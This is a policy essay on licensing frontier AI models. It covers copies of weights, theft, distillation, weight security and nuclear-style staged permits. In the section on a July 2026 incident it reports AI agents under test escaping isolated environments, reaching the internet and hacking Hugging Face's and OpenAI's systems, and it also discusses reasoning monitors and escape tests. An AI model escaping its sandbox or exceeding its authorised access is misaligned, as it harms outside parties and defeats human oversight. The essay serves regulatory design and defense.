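D published its older model two years ago and has no list of the people who downloaded it. If the agency finds a fault in that model, D can take down its download page and warn users, but it can't recall the copies.

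The best evidence on how companies use published weights is the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the companies' answers:

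- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs.
- Neither company has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, and neither has paid one.

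The lack of a contract matters most for licensing. If a government suspended Alibaba's license, Airbnb's copies of Alibaba's model would keep working because Airbnb runs them itself.

Accounts differ on how long it would take to remove these models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, reported that the chairs warned of several years and billions of dollars. But in the foreword, published with the full text by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), those figures describe earlier foreign technology, such as Huawei's network equipment. The chairs write that replacing an AI model can take "months of work". DoorDash estimates six months for one model embedded in a larger system. Both timescales could be right, since a company might replace one model in months while the whole country took years. Companies adapt and rename models and build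 them into other products without disclosing where they came from, so nobody knows where all the copies are.

The Trump administration has mostly left published models alone. Its voluntary framework for frontier models explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials considered sanctioning Chinese makers of open models and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them, The Decoder reported. Tom's Hardware described a draft order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. By September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

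### How far open-weight models trail

If the agency stops D from publishing M, the benefit lasts until another developer publishes something equally capable. Recent measurements suggest that this usually takes months:

- On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.
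- Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.
- On hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai was six to seven months behind, as Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated in October.
- AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put the earlier GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on hacking. The gap for previous open-weight models had been six to ten months.

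Public test scores may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by about eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

A refusal that binds only D would therefore probably cause a delay of three to ten months. The delay could be longer if foreign developers stopped publishing their best models, and the House chairs write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to them.

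### Licensed hosting

Developers also give copies of closed models to other companies on purpose. For example, Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon copies each provider's model into accounts that Amazon runs and the provider can't enter. If D made a similar deal, D could withdraw its permission, but only the cloud company could switch the copy off.

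Copies run by contracted hosts should be easy for a regulator to handle. The developer knows every host, and each one has a legal department and a large data center. The model license should list the hosts, and their contracts should require them to stop serving the model as soon as the regulator suspends it. The regulator should send the order to the hosts as well as the developer, so that no host can delay by waiting for the developer's instructions.

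Each extra copy gives more people a chance to leak the weights. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

### Theft

There is much less public evidence about stolen weights than about published ones. In a related case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centers. Ding had copied confidential files for nearly a year. The files weren't model weights, but an insider at D could try to copy M in the same way.

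If someone stole a model, its developer and the agency might not know that the copy existed. Suspending a license wouldn't deter the thief, who had already committed a crime. It would matter more to an honest company if the thief offered it the model under another name. If the law forbade running an unlicensed model, that company would have a reason to ask where the model came from.

### Training on a model's outputs

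A rival can copy some of M's abilities without getting its weights. It sends M many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In April, the White House promised to help companies detect unauthorized extraction, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Three months later, the director of the White House science office said that Moonshot may have used a covert platform to distill American models on a large scale, according to a July update from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

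If each of those 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of the 33 trillion on which D trained M. Distillation can teach a model valuable skills, but a rival that wants to match M still has to do most of its training on other data, in a long run on many chips. A regulator in the rival's country could notice that run.

### What each license can still do

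The table below shows whom the agency can order to stop after each kind of copying, and whether the copies would stop running in practice. It assumes the law forbids anyone to run an unlicensed frontier model and forbids D to release one.

| License | Someone has published weights | Other firms host M | Someone has stolen M | A rival has trained on M's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model license for M | Every user must stop. Large services would, but private servers might not. | D and the hosts must stop, and inspectors can check. | Anyone using the copy must stop. The thief probably won't. | None. The rival's model is a new one and needs its own license. |
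| Developer license for D | D must stop distributing and updating M. Existing copies keep running. | D must withdraw its permission, and the hosts then stop. | D must improve its security. The stolen copy keeps running. | D must block suspicious accounts. The rival's model keeps running. |
| Training permit | None, because the run is over. | None. | D must guard the copies it saves during a run. A copy that has already left keeps running. | The rival needs a permit if its own run is large enough, and the agency can stop that run. |
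| Data-center license | Licensed sites must refuse to run M if the agency orders it. Small servers keep running. | The host must stop serving M at its licensed sites. | Licensed sites must refuse M, if they can recognize it. | The site's operator must report the rival's run and can cut it off. |

These powers stop at the border unless the user, host or rival also does business in the agency's country.

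The model license keeps the widest legal force, but only because the table is based on a law that covers use as well as release. If the law forbade only release, a company in Airbnb's position could lawfully keep using the model.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests requiring commercial buyers of AI to check that a model's registration is valid, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. Software might do this every time the buyer used the model over the internet. If the government suspended the registration, law-abiding customers would stop using the model almost at once. This would work well for hosted copies and would give foreign developers a reason to register. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty should apply to a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use. It should if the aim is to stop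 the use of published copies, because a duty on buyers alone might not cover companies that download a model for free.

A data-center license is the most practical way to control large services that run a copied model. The 180-day threshold for licensing a site was 16,000 chips, enough for 2,000 eight-chip servers that could each run M. Lowering the threshold to eight chips would cover more ordinary businesses and universities than an agency could inspect. The agency would do better to concentrate on large sites and cloud companies, and accept that some small users will escape.

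A ban on a model may do little to stop criminals, even when it binds every lawful company. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A Korean ban on that model probably would not have stopped the attacker.

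### The case that licensing is unenforceable

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, so the government has to watch data centers. But training gets cheaper every year, so the government has to watch ever smaller sites and needs other countries to do the same. They note that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, was trained on only 384 chips over two months, for what they estimate was less than $1 million.

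They allow that a license only for the most powerful models might be more feasible, but expect it to buy "at most" a few years. The numbers for M give a similar answer. With Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months, the cost of matching M would fall from $420 million to $1 million after

log2(420) × 8 months ≈ 70 months,

or a little under six years. Cheaper chips would shorten that. A rival wouldn't need to wait so long to train an equivalent, since several companies can already spend $100 million.

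Supporters of licensing can reply that even a short delay is useful. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If software companies have a strong hacking model several months before attackers do, they can find and repair many flaws first. AISI has warned that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves them less time, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Delay helps only if defenders use it, so an agency that refused to let D publish M should encourage D to give defenders access through its own service, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

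Another reply is that most businesses obey the law. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cites a source close to the administration who said that even measures short of a ban would discourage American companies from using Chinese open models. How much this improves safety depends on what is wrong with M. If M has started deceiving its users, the companies that run it are among the victims and will usually want to stop. But if M helps criminals break into banks, the danger falls very little when honest companies obey the law.

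Controls before release avoid most of the enforcement problem, because while D holds the only copy of M, the agency can stop its use by giving orders to one company. This is a good answer to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument in D's case, but not in the case of a foreign developer that publishes its weights without asking the agency. Their argument is strongest against using a national license to keep a capability out of criminals' hands for long. It is much weaker against licensing in general, since an agency can still control what the large companies in its own country train, release and host.

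### Keeping the weights secure

Since a suspension does so little about stolen weights, the license should concentrate on preventing theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers of the most powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. A developer license could contain the same duty and add some requirements:

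- Keep a register of every full copy, including saved copies from training and copies at other companies.
- Require two people to approve any transfer of the weights.
- Keep the weights encrypted whenever they aren't in use.
- Limit how fast data can leave the machines that store them.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data in this way. Suppose D capped the flow from its storage machines at 10 megabits per second. Sending out M's full three terabytes would take

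(3 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^7 = 2.4 million seconds,

or 28 days, instead of 40 minutes over the connection between D's two sites. A thief who first compressed M to 4 bits would still need a week, so D's security staff would have a fair chance of noticing. The cap wouldn't stop an employee who could walk out with a hard drive, which is why the rule about two people is needed too.

These conditions belong in the developer license. The site license should impose matching duties on the owner of Site B.

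### A separate permission to release weights

Publishing a model's weights should need its own permission, because it is the one step the developer can't undo. Approval to sell the model as a service shouldn't count as approval to publish it, because the developer's filters and monitoring protect the service but don't come with the weights.

The agency would have to test M differently for this permission. The House chairs write that users can strip the safeguards from a published model for a few thousand dollars of computing. The agency should try to remove M's safeguards, train it further on dangerous subjects, and test the result. It should also compare M with models anyone can already download. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is just as good at hacking, refusing to allow M's release would protect very few people.

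A waiting period would also help. D could sell M as a service for six months before publishing the weights, so that many faults would surface while D could still fix every copy. If recent trends hold, M might by then be only slightly better than the best open-weight models, and the decision about publishing the weights would often be easy.

Fortune (2024) reported that the US Commerce Department saw no need yet to restrict open weights, and there are still good reasons to keep any restriction narrow. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mozilla describes a model that diagnoses cassava disease on farmers' phones in East Africa without an internet connection. A permission requirement that applied only to frontier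 models wouldn't affect a model that small. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that when thousands of applications depend on the same model, one security flaw exposes all of them. An agency that refused every release would make such a shared failure more likely and would face the strongest form of the free speech objection.

A Chinese developer such as Moonshot has no reason to ask an American agency for permission to publish weights in China, so someone else would have to apply. Just Security proposes making all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, pass safety tests before they can enter the American market. The first large American company that wanted to host such a model could apply, and others could rely on the result for the same weights. If the model failed, individuals could still download it from abroad, but licensed data centers and large businesses could not use it.

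The agency could attach conditions to a release permission, although it could never get the weights back. It could require D to publish a hash of each file so that hosts could recognize unmodified copies. It could also require D to warn registered hosts within a day of finding a serious fault. If the agency later suspended the permission, D would have to stop distributing M and registered hosts would have to stop serving it. Anyone else with the file and a server could keep running it, so the agency should grant the permission only if it could accept M remaining in use indefinitely.

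## How the four map onto construction permits and operating licenses

Permission to publish a model's weights would be the last in a series of decisions about that model. Nuclear regulators have worked in stages since the 1950s, issuing a permit to build a plant and then a license to run it. To copy them, an agency would have to define when developers stop building an AI model and start operating it, which is difficult.

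### Two permissions for one reactor

Under the two-step procedure, a company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary design and a study of the site. The regulator can grant the permit before the design is final, but it has to find that the open safety questions can reasonably wait and that the company has a plan to answer them before it finishes the plant. The permit allows construction, but it doesn't approve the safety of any design feature unless the company asks for that.

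The company completes the design while it builds, then applies for an operating license. The regulator reviews the final design, the finished plant, the emergency plans and operator training.

By the time the regulator decides on an operating license, the company has spent most of its money. In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, let a group of companies start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, although its own advisory committee doubted there was enough evidence that it would be safe. Labor unions sued, partly because they expected that the Commission would find it very hard to refuse a finished plant a license. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), reasoning that the companies were building at their own risk and that the Commission could not count their spending in favor of a license. Justice William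 O. Douglas dissented, writing that no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". Fermi 1 got its license in 1963, and part of its fuel melted in 1966.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company got a construction permit in 1973 for a reactor at Shoreham, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. It first estimated the cost at under $100 million and eventually spent about $5.5 billion.

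After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, while the company was still building, the NRC began requiring a workable emergency plan for the area around a plant before it would license full-power operation. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that people could not safely evacuate that part of Long Island and refused to take part in any plan. New York State supported the county.

The NRC let the company load fuel and then, from July 1985, run the reactor at up to 5% of full power for tests. In 1987 it changed its rules so that it could approve a utility's own emergency plan when local governments refused to cooperate. It issued a full-power license in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never sold any electricity. The state bought the plant for $1, and Long Island's electricity customers paid most of the construction cost.

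The NRC had a defensible reason for the 1987 change, because the old rule gave a county nearly a veto over a federal license. But it made the change while two finished plants, Shoreham and Seabrook in New Hampshire, were waiting for licenses, so it was under the pressure Douglas had described. At Shoreham, the second permission was a real decision only because New York was willing to make customers pay for a plant they couldn't use.

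The low-power tests were equivalent to about two days at full power, but they made the reactor radioactive, so dismantling it cost around $180 million. The new owner also had to pay Philadelphia Electric to take the slightly used fuel for its Limerick plant.

D would put similar pressure on an AI agency, though for somewhat different reasons. At $2 per chip-hour, its new run will cost about $830 million when it is finished, more than half of last year's revenue. If the agency refused the model, D would still have Site A and could use the chips for something else, whereas a reactor building has almost no other use. But delay would hurt D far more than it hurts a power company. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a rival could match D's model after six months with

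2^(−6/8) ≈ 0.6

of the computing. After the nearly four years that Shoreham spent between its low-power and full-power licenses, the rival would need only about a sixtieth. D's executives would therefore press for a fast answer, and the agency should have a deadline. A training permit should also state, as the Supreme Court did for Fermi 1, that the developer trains at its own risk.

### The combined license

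The NRC created a single license for construction and operation in 1989, and Congress wrote it into the Atomic Energy Act in 1992. Under the older procedure, companies started building with unfinished designs, and the NRC changed its requirements during construction. The main arguments about safety then came at the end, when changes were most expensive and every month of delay added interest on the construction loans.

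With a combined license, most of these arguments happen at the start. The company submits a much more complete design, often one the NRC has already certified. Under the rules in the eCFR, the NRC must list in the license the inspections and tests that the finished plant has to pass.

Before the company may operate the plant, the Commission must still find that the plant meets the license's acceptance criteria, under a related rule in eCFR. The procedure, as reproduced on FindLaw, requires the NRC to publish a notice at least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel. Anyone whose interests the plant may affect then has 60 days to ask for a hearing on whether it meets the criteria. NRC's *Template for 10 CFR 52.103(g) Finding* has one sentence declaring that the criteria are met and another giving the effective date.

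Someone who thinks the criteria themselves are inadequate has a weaker remedy, which is to petition the NRC to change the license. Even if the Commission grants the petition, the company can load fuel unless the Commission's order takes effect immediately.

The third reactor at Vogtle got its combined license in February 2012. After the company completed 398 sets of inspections and tests, the NRC made the finding in August 2022, and the company loaded fuel that October. The license settled the design early, but it didn't keep the project on schedule or on budget. The owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina also got combined licenses in 2012 and abandoned their two reactors five years later after spending about $9 billion.

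### The rules in 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to revise its regulations wholesale. Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, is now in the federal regulations. CustomsMobile's *Operation under a combined license* shows it in a version of their nuclear title last revised in April 2026.

Part 53 speeds up parts of the review but keeps the stages. It defines a combined license, in Lexaris's copy, as a construction permit and an operating license in one, with conditions. It also keeps the notice and the chance of a hearing before fuel loading, according to eCFR's *Operation under a combined license*.

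In 2025 the Commission also decided that a small reactor fueled at the factory and shipped to a site isn't operating while built-in features prevent a chain reaction. For these reactors, the start of operation therefore moved from the arrival of the fuel to the removal of those features.

Companies with unusual designs have gone back to the two-step route. For example, Kairos Power got a construction permit in December 2023 for a test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt, and it needs a separate operating license to run the reactor. Two steps let a company start building before it knows every detail. A combined license works best when the plant is a copy of an approved design, because someone has to write the acceptance criteria years in advance.

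Frontier models are much more like Kairos's reactor than like a copy. An agency that approved D's run under a combined license would have to specify in advance every test the finished model must pass. If the model had a dangerous ability that nobody had listed, D could argue that the model had still met the criteria. An AI agency could use a combined license for a model that closely resembled an approved one, such as a new version of M with more recent training data, but it should keep a full second decision for D's largest run yet.

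### Where each license fits

A data center fits the nuclear pattern closely because a company builds it and then runs it. It already needs several permits, though none of them concerns AI. A building department checks the structure and the wiring. Under the Clean Air Act, a large source of pollution generally needs one permit before construction and another to operate.

xAI's Memphis data center is an example of how little these permits have to do with what a site computes. It ran partly on gas turbines, and local officials accepted that turbines in place for less than a year didn't need a permit. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines there. The Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 that July. By then xAI had already trained Grok 3, its main model, at the site and released it. In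 January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in a new rule that its air standards apply to such turbines even when they are temporary.

The county had authority to regulate the exhaust but not to ask about the model. An AI agency shouldn't substitute air permits for its own, because they would miss sites with clean power and cover harmless ones with old generators. But the agency could learn from an application for 150 megawatts of generators that someone is planning a large site, often months before the chips arrive.

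A training run involves both construction and operation. D operates Site A to construct a model there, so the same 12 weeks of work could need an operating license for the building and a construction permit for the weights. A shipyard likewise needs permission to operate before it can build a ship. But a bill that requires only "a license to operate AI" doesn't make clear whether D needs one during training.

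A model license resembles an operating license, because D would apply for it with a finished model and test results. A developer license covers both stages. If it lists approved runs and approved models separately, adding a run is like granting a construction permit, and adding a model is like granting an operating license. D would then hold one license that contains two decisions, as a combined license does, but the agency could consider new dangers when deciding whether to add a model.

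### The July 2026 incident

Nuclear regulators can safely leave the hardest decision until the end of construction because an unfinished reactor can't have a nuclear accident. Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, and the dangerous materials, called fission products, build up after the chain reaction starts. A model has no comparable safe period, since it can act in the world while its developer is still training or testing it.

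OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't intend to release. Agents running on these models were supposed to work inside isolated test computers, many without internet access. On May 26, during training, one agent reached the internet anyway. A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorized access of this kind in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how significant it was.

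The serious breach came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents that were stuck on difficult problems got back onto the internet, shared what they had found with each other, and searched other companies' systems for the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

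OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, eleven days after the agents regained internet access. It disclosed its part in the breach two days later. Customers' data was unaffected. OpenAI isolated the main model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI could have ended the incident sooner with tools it already had. For these tests, it hadn't turned on its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

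The tested models also lacked protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The models were therefore more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been as products, at least in this respect. Nobody would run a reactor for the first time with its safety systems disconnected, but developers test models without restraints to find out what the models can do.

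Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta have both said since the incident that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

A license required only for release would have missed the problem. On July 8, the day the agents regained internet access, Axios reported that the government had cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 played a part in the breach, but OpenAI attributes most of it to the unreleased model, which would never become a product.

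### Models that stay inside

Developers routinely have models that the public hasn't seen, if only because testing takes time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Tech Wire Asia described the unreleased model in the July incident as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 involved, while OpenAI wrote only that the two were comparable in scale. Rep. George Whitesides' office notes in a news release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that the most advanced systems at the largest laboratories aren't always the ones the public sees.

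Automated AI research is one of the most consequential ways a company can use such a model, according to *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behavior. A developer could use a secret model to design a stronger one, then use that one to design another, without ever needing a release license.

Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, responded to the July incident with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct a Commerce Department center to track how well AI systems do AI research. Federal evaluators could ask developers how much of this work happens without human review. That would give the government information it lacks, but the bill, as its sponsors describe it, doesn't create a permission that the government could refuse or suspend.

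### What should count as loading fuel

An AI law needs an equivalent of fuel loading, the moment when a developer is no longer only building and needs the second permission. There are three plausible candidates.

A model's first run with tools is the closest match to fuel loading, because an accident can then reach people outside the company. Tools let the model run programs, search the web or send requests to other computers. The first run with them often happens in the middle of training, since developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to use tools.

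A developer can start millions of sessions with tools in one run, so the agency can't approve each of them. It could instead inspect the test environment once, before the first session. The training permit would list acceptance criteria, much like those for a reactor:

- Hired hackers fail to get out of the environment.
- Monitoring software covers every session and alerts a person to dangerous behavior.
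- Staff can stop all the sessions within a stated number of minutes.

Some of OpenAI's rules could serve as a starting point. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It expects staff to pause the work after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

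Inspection alone isn't enough, though. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Continuous monitoring matters more than the initial inspection, especially for models that are good at finding such flaws.

At the **first internal use**, D's staff start relying on the model for real work. The agency can test the model itself, which it couldn't do before training, and customers aren't using it yet, so they wouldn't complain about an interruption.

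Testing is hard to distinguish from use. For example, D might ask the halfway copy to fix a bug as a test, then keep the repaired code. A workable rule would treat a model as in use once its output goes into anything except its own training and testing. Under this rule, D could run as many tests as it liked, but it couldn't put the repaired code into its products or let the halfway copy design the next model.

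**Release** is the easiest moment to identify, and it matters most for misuse by outsiders. If release counts as the start of operation, the operating license comes too late to prevent an accident like the one in July.

The best arrangement would use all three for different decisions. D would satisfy the agency about its test environment before giving the model tools, get permission before using the model internally, and get further approval before selling it. Shoreham's 5% power license is a good precedent for the middle stage. The agency could first let a few dozen of D's staff use the model for ordinary programming, with AI research forbidden, and lift the limits after a month without problems.

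Testing an AI model is also easier to reverse than testing Shoreham was. The low-power tests contaminated the plant permanently, whereas D can test a model for a week, switch it off and have the same file as before. Testing a model is irreversible only if something escapes the test environment, which is another reason to put the first check on that environment.

### Where current proposals draw the line

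OpenAI's own proposal from June 2026, a month before the incident, would have the government test models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could release the model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The proposal is therefore weaker than an operating license even at the stage it covers. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

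Khan also notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI systems' progress in improving themselves. This is a serious problem for a license for internal use, which would mostly address those dangers. The agency would have to start with rough tests and conditions on supervision.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act goes furthest toward treating internal use as a separate stage, since the government would test a model before internal or external deployment. Hashim and colleagues report that the regulator could also require a developer to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which they think would let it ban fully automated AI research. When the sponsors published their outline in November, Sara Jacobs's office quoted her complaint that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. The draft addresses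 that complaint better than the MONITOR Act, which requires approval only for release.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause urged the Senate to adopt a similar requirement that models undergo more examination before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act was milder. Large developers would have had to cover decisions about internal as well as external deployment in their own safety frameworks, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

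Suppose D's training run has reached its halfway test, and D wants to use the saved copy for its own AI research while training continues.

| Rule | Continuing the run | Using the halfway copy for research | Selling the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training permit, then a license for any use | Allowed until the next test point | D needs the second permission | D needs permission for sale |
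| Combined license | Allowed if D keeps to its conditions | The agency must first find that the copy meets the listed criteria | The same, if the license covers sale |
| MONITOR Act | No approval needed | No approval needed | Approval needed |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No approval needed, but the regulator could limit the growth in capabilities | Government tests come first | Government tests come first, and the Secretary can block the release |
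| FRONTIER Act, July text | No approval needed, but an emergency order could stop it | The same | The same, and D must publish a report |
| OpenAI's proposal | No approval needed | No approval needed | A government evaluation that can't block the sale |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Stops during the pause, if the model counts as "advanced" | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |

The current proposals differ mostly in the middle column. D's managers may care most about that column, because a model that speeds up their research could be worth more to them in the laboratory than on the market.

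The EU's AI Act doesn't license models, but it raises the same question about where duties begin. The law firm Weil advises that the Act generally doesn't cover a general-purpose model used only internally, provided that the model isn't essential for providing a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal models and discusses the main objections, including the Act's exception for scientific research.

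If D used the halfway copy to screen customers' requests to M in Europe, the copy would probably be essential to a service and so be covered. If D used it only to design experiments, D could claim the research exception. This is backwards for safety, because a model that designs its successors needs at least as much supervision as one that filters messages.

### Models that never stop learning

Staged licensing assumes that construction ends, but D retrains M every week. Each update takes only about 12.5 hours at Site A, and a full year of updates uses less than 10^26 operations, so a rule based only on the computing in new training would not apply to M during that year. Future models might learn continuously from their work, and each large customer might have a version that has learned different things.

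This could be handled the way reactor licenses do it, with technical specifications that set the limits within which a plant may run. Operators can make thousands of ordinary adjustments within those limits without asking permission. If an important safety system is out of order, the company generally has a fixed time to repair it before it must shut the reactor down.

M's license could set limits on its behavior in the same way, with a short set of tests after each weekly update. If the results fell outside the limits, D would have to keep serving the last approved copy until the agency had reviewed the new one. A model that learned continuously would instead need scheduled tests, perhaps daily, and its developer would have to be able to restore an approved copy within an hour.

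Customers' own versions are harder to test because D might have 10,000 of them. D could test a random sample each day, along with every version that has changed unusually fast. Any version with new access to tools should go through the full tests first, even if it has learned very little.
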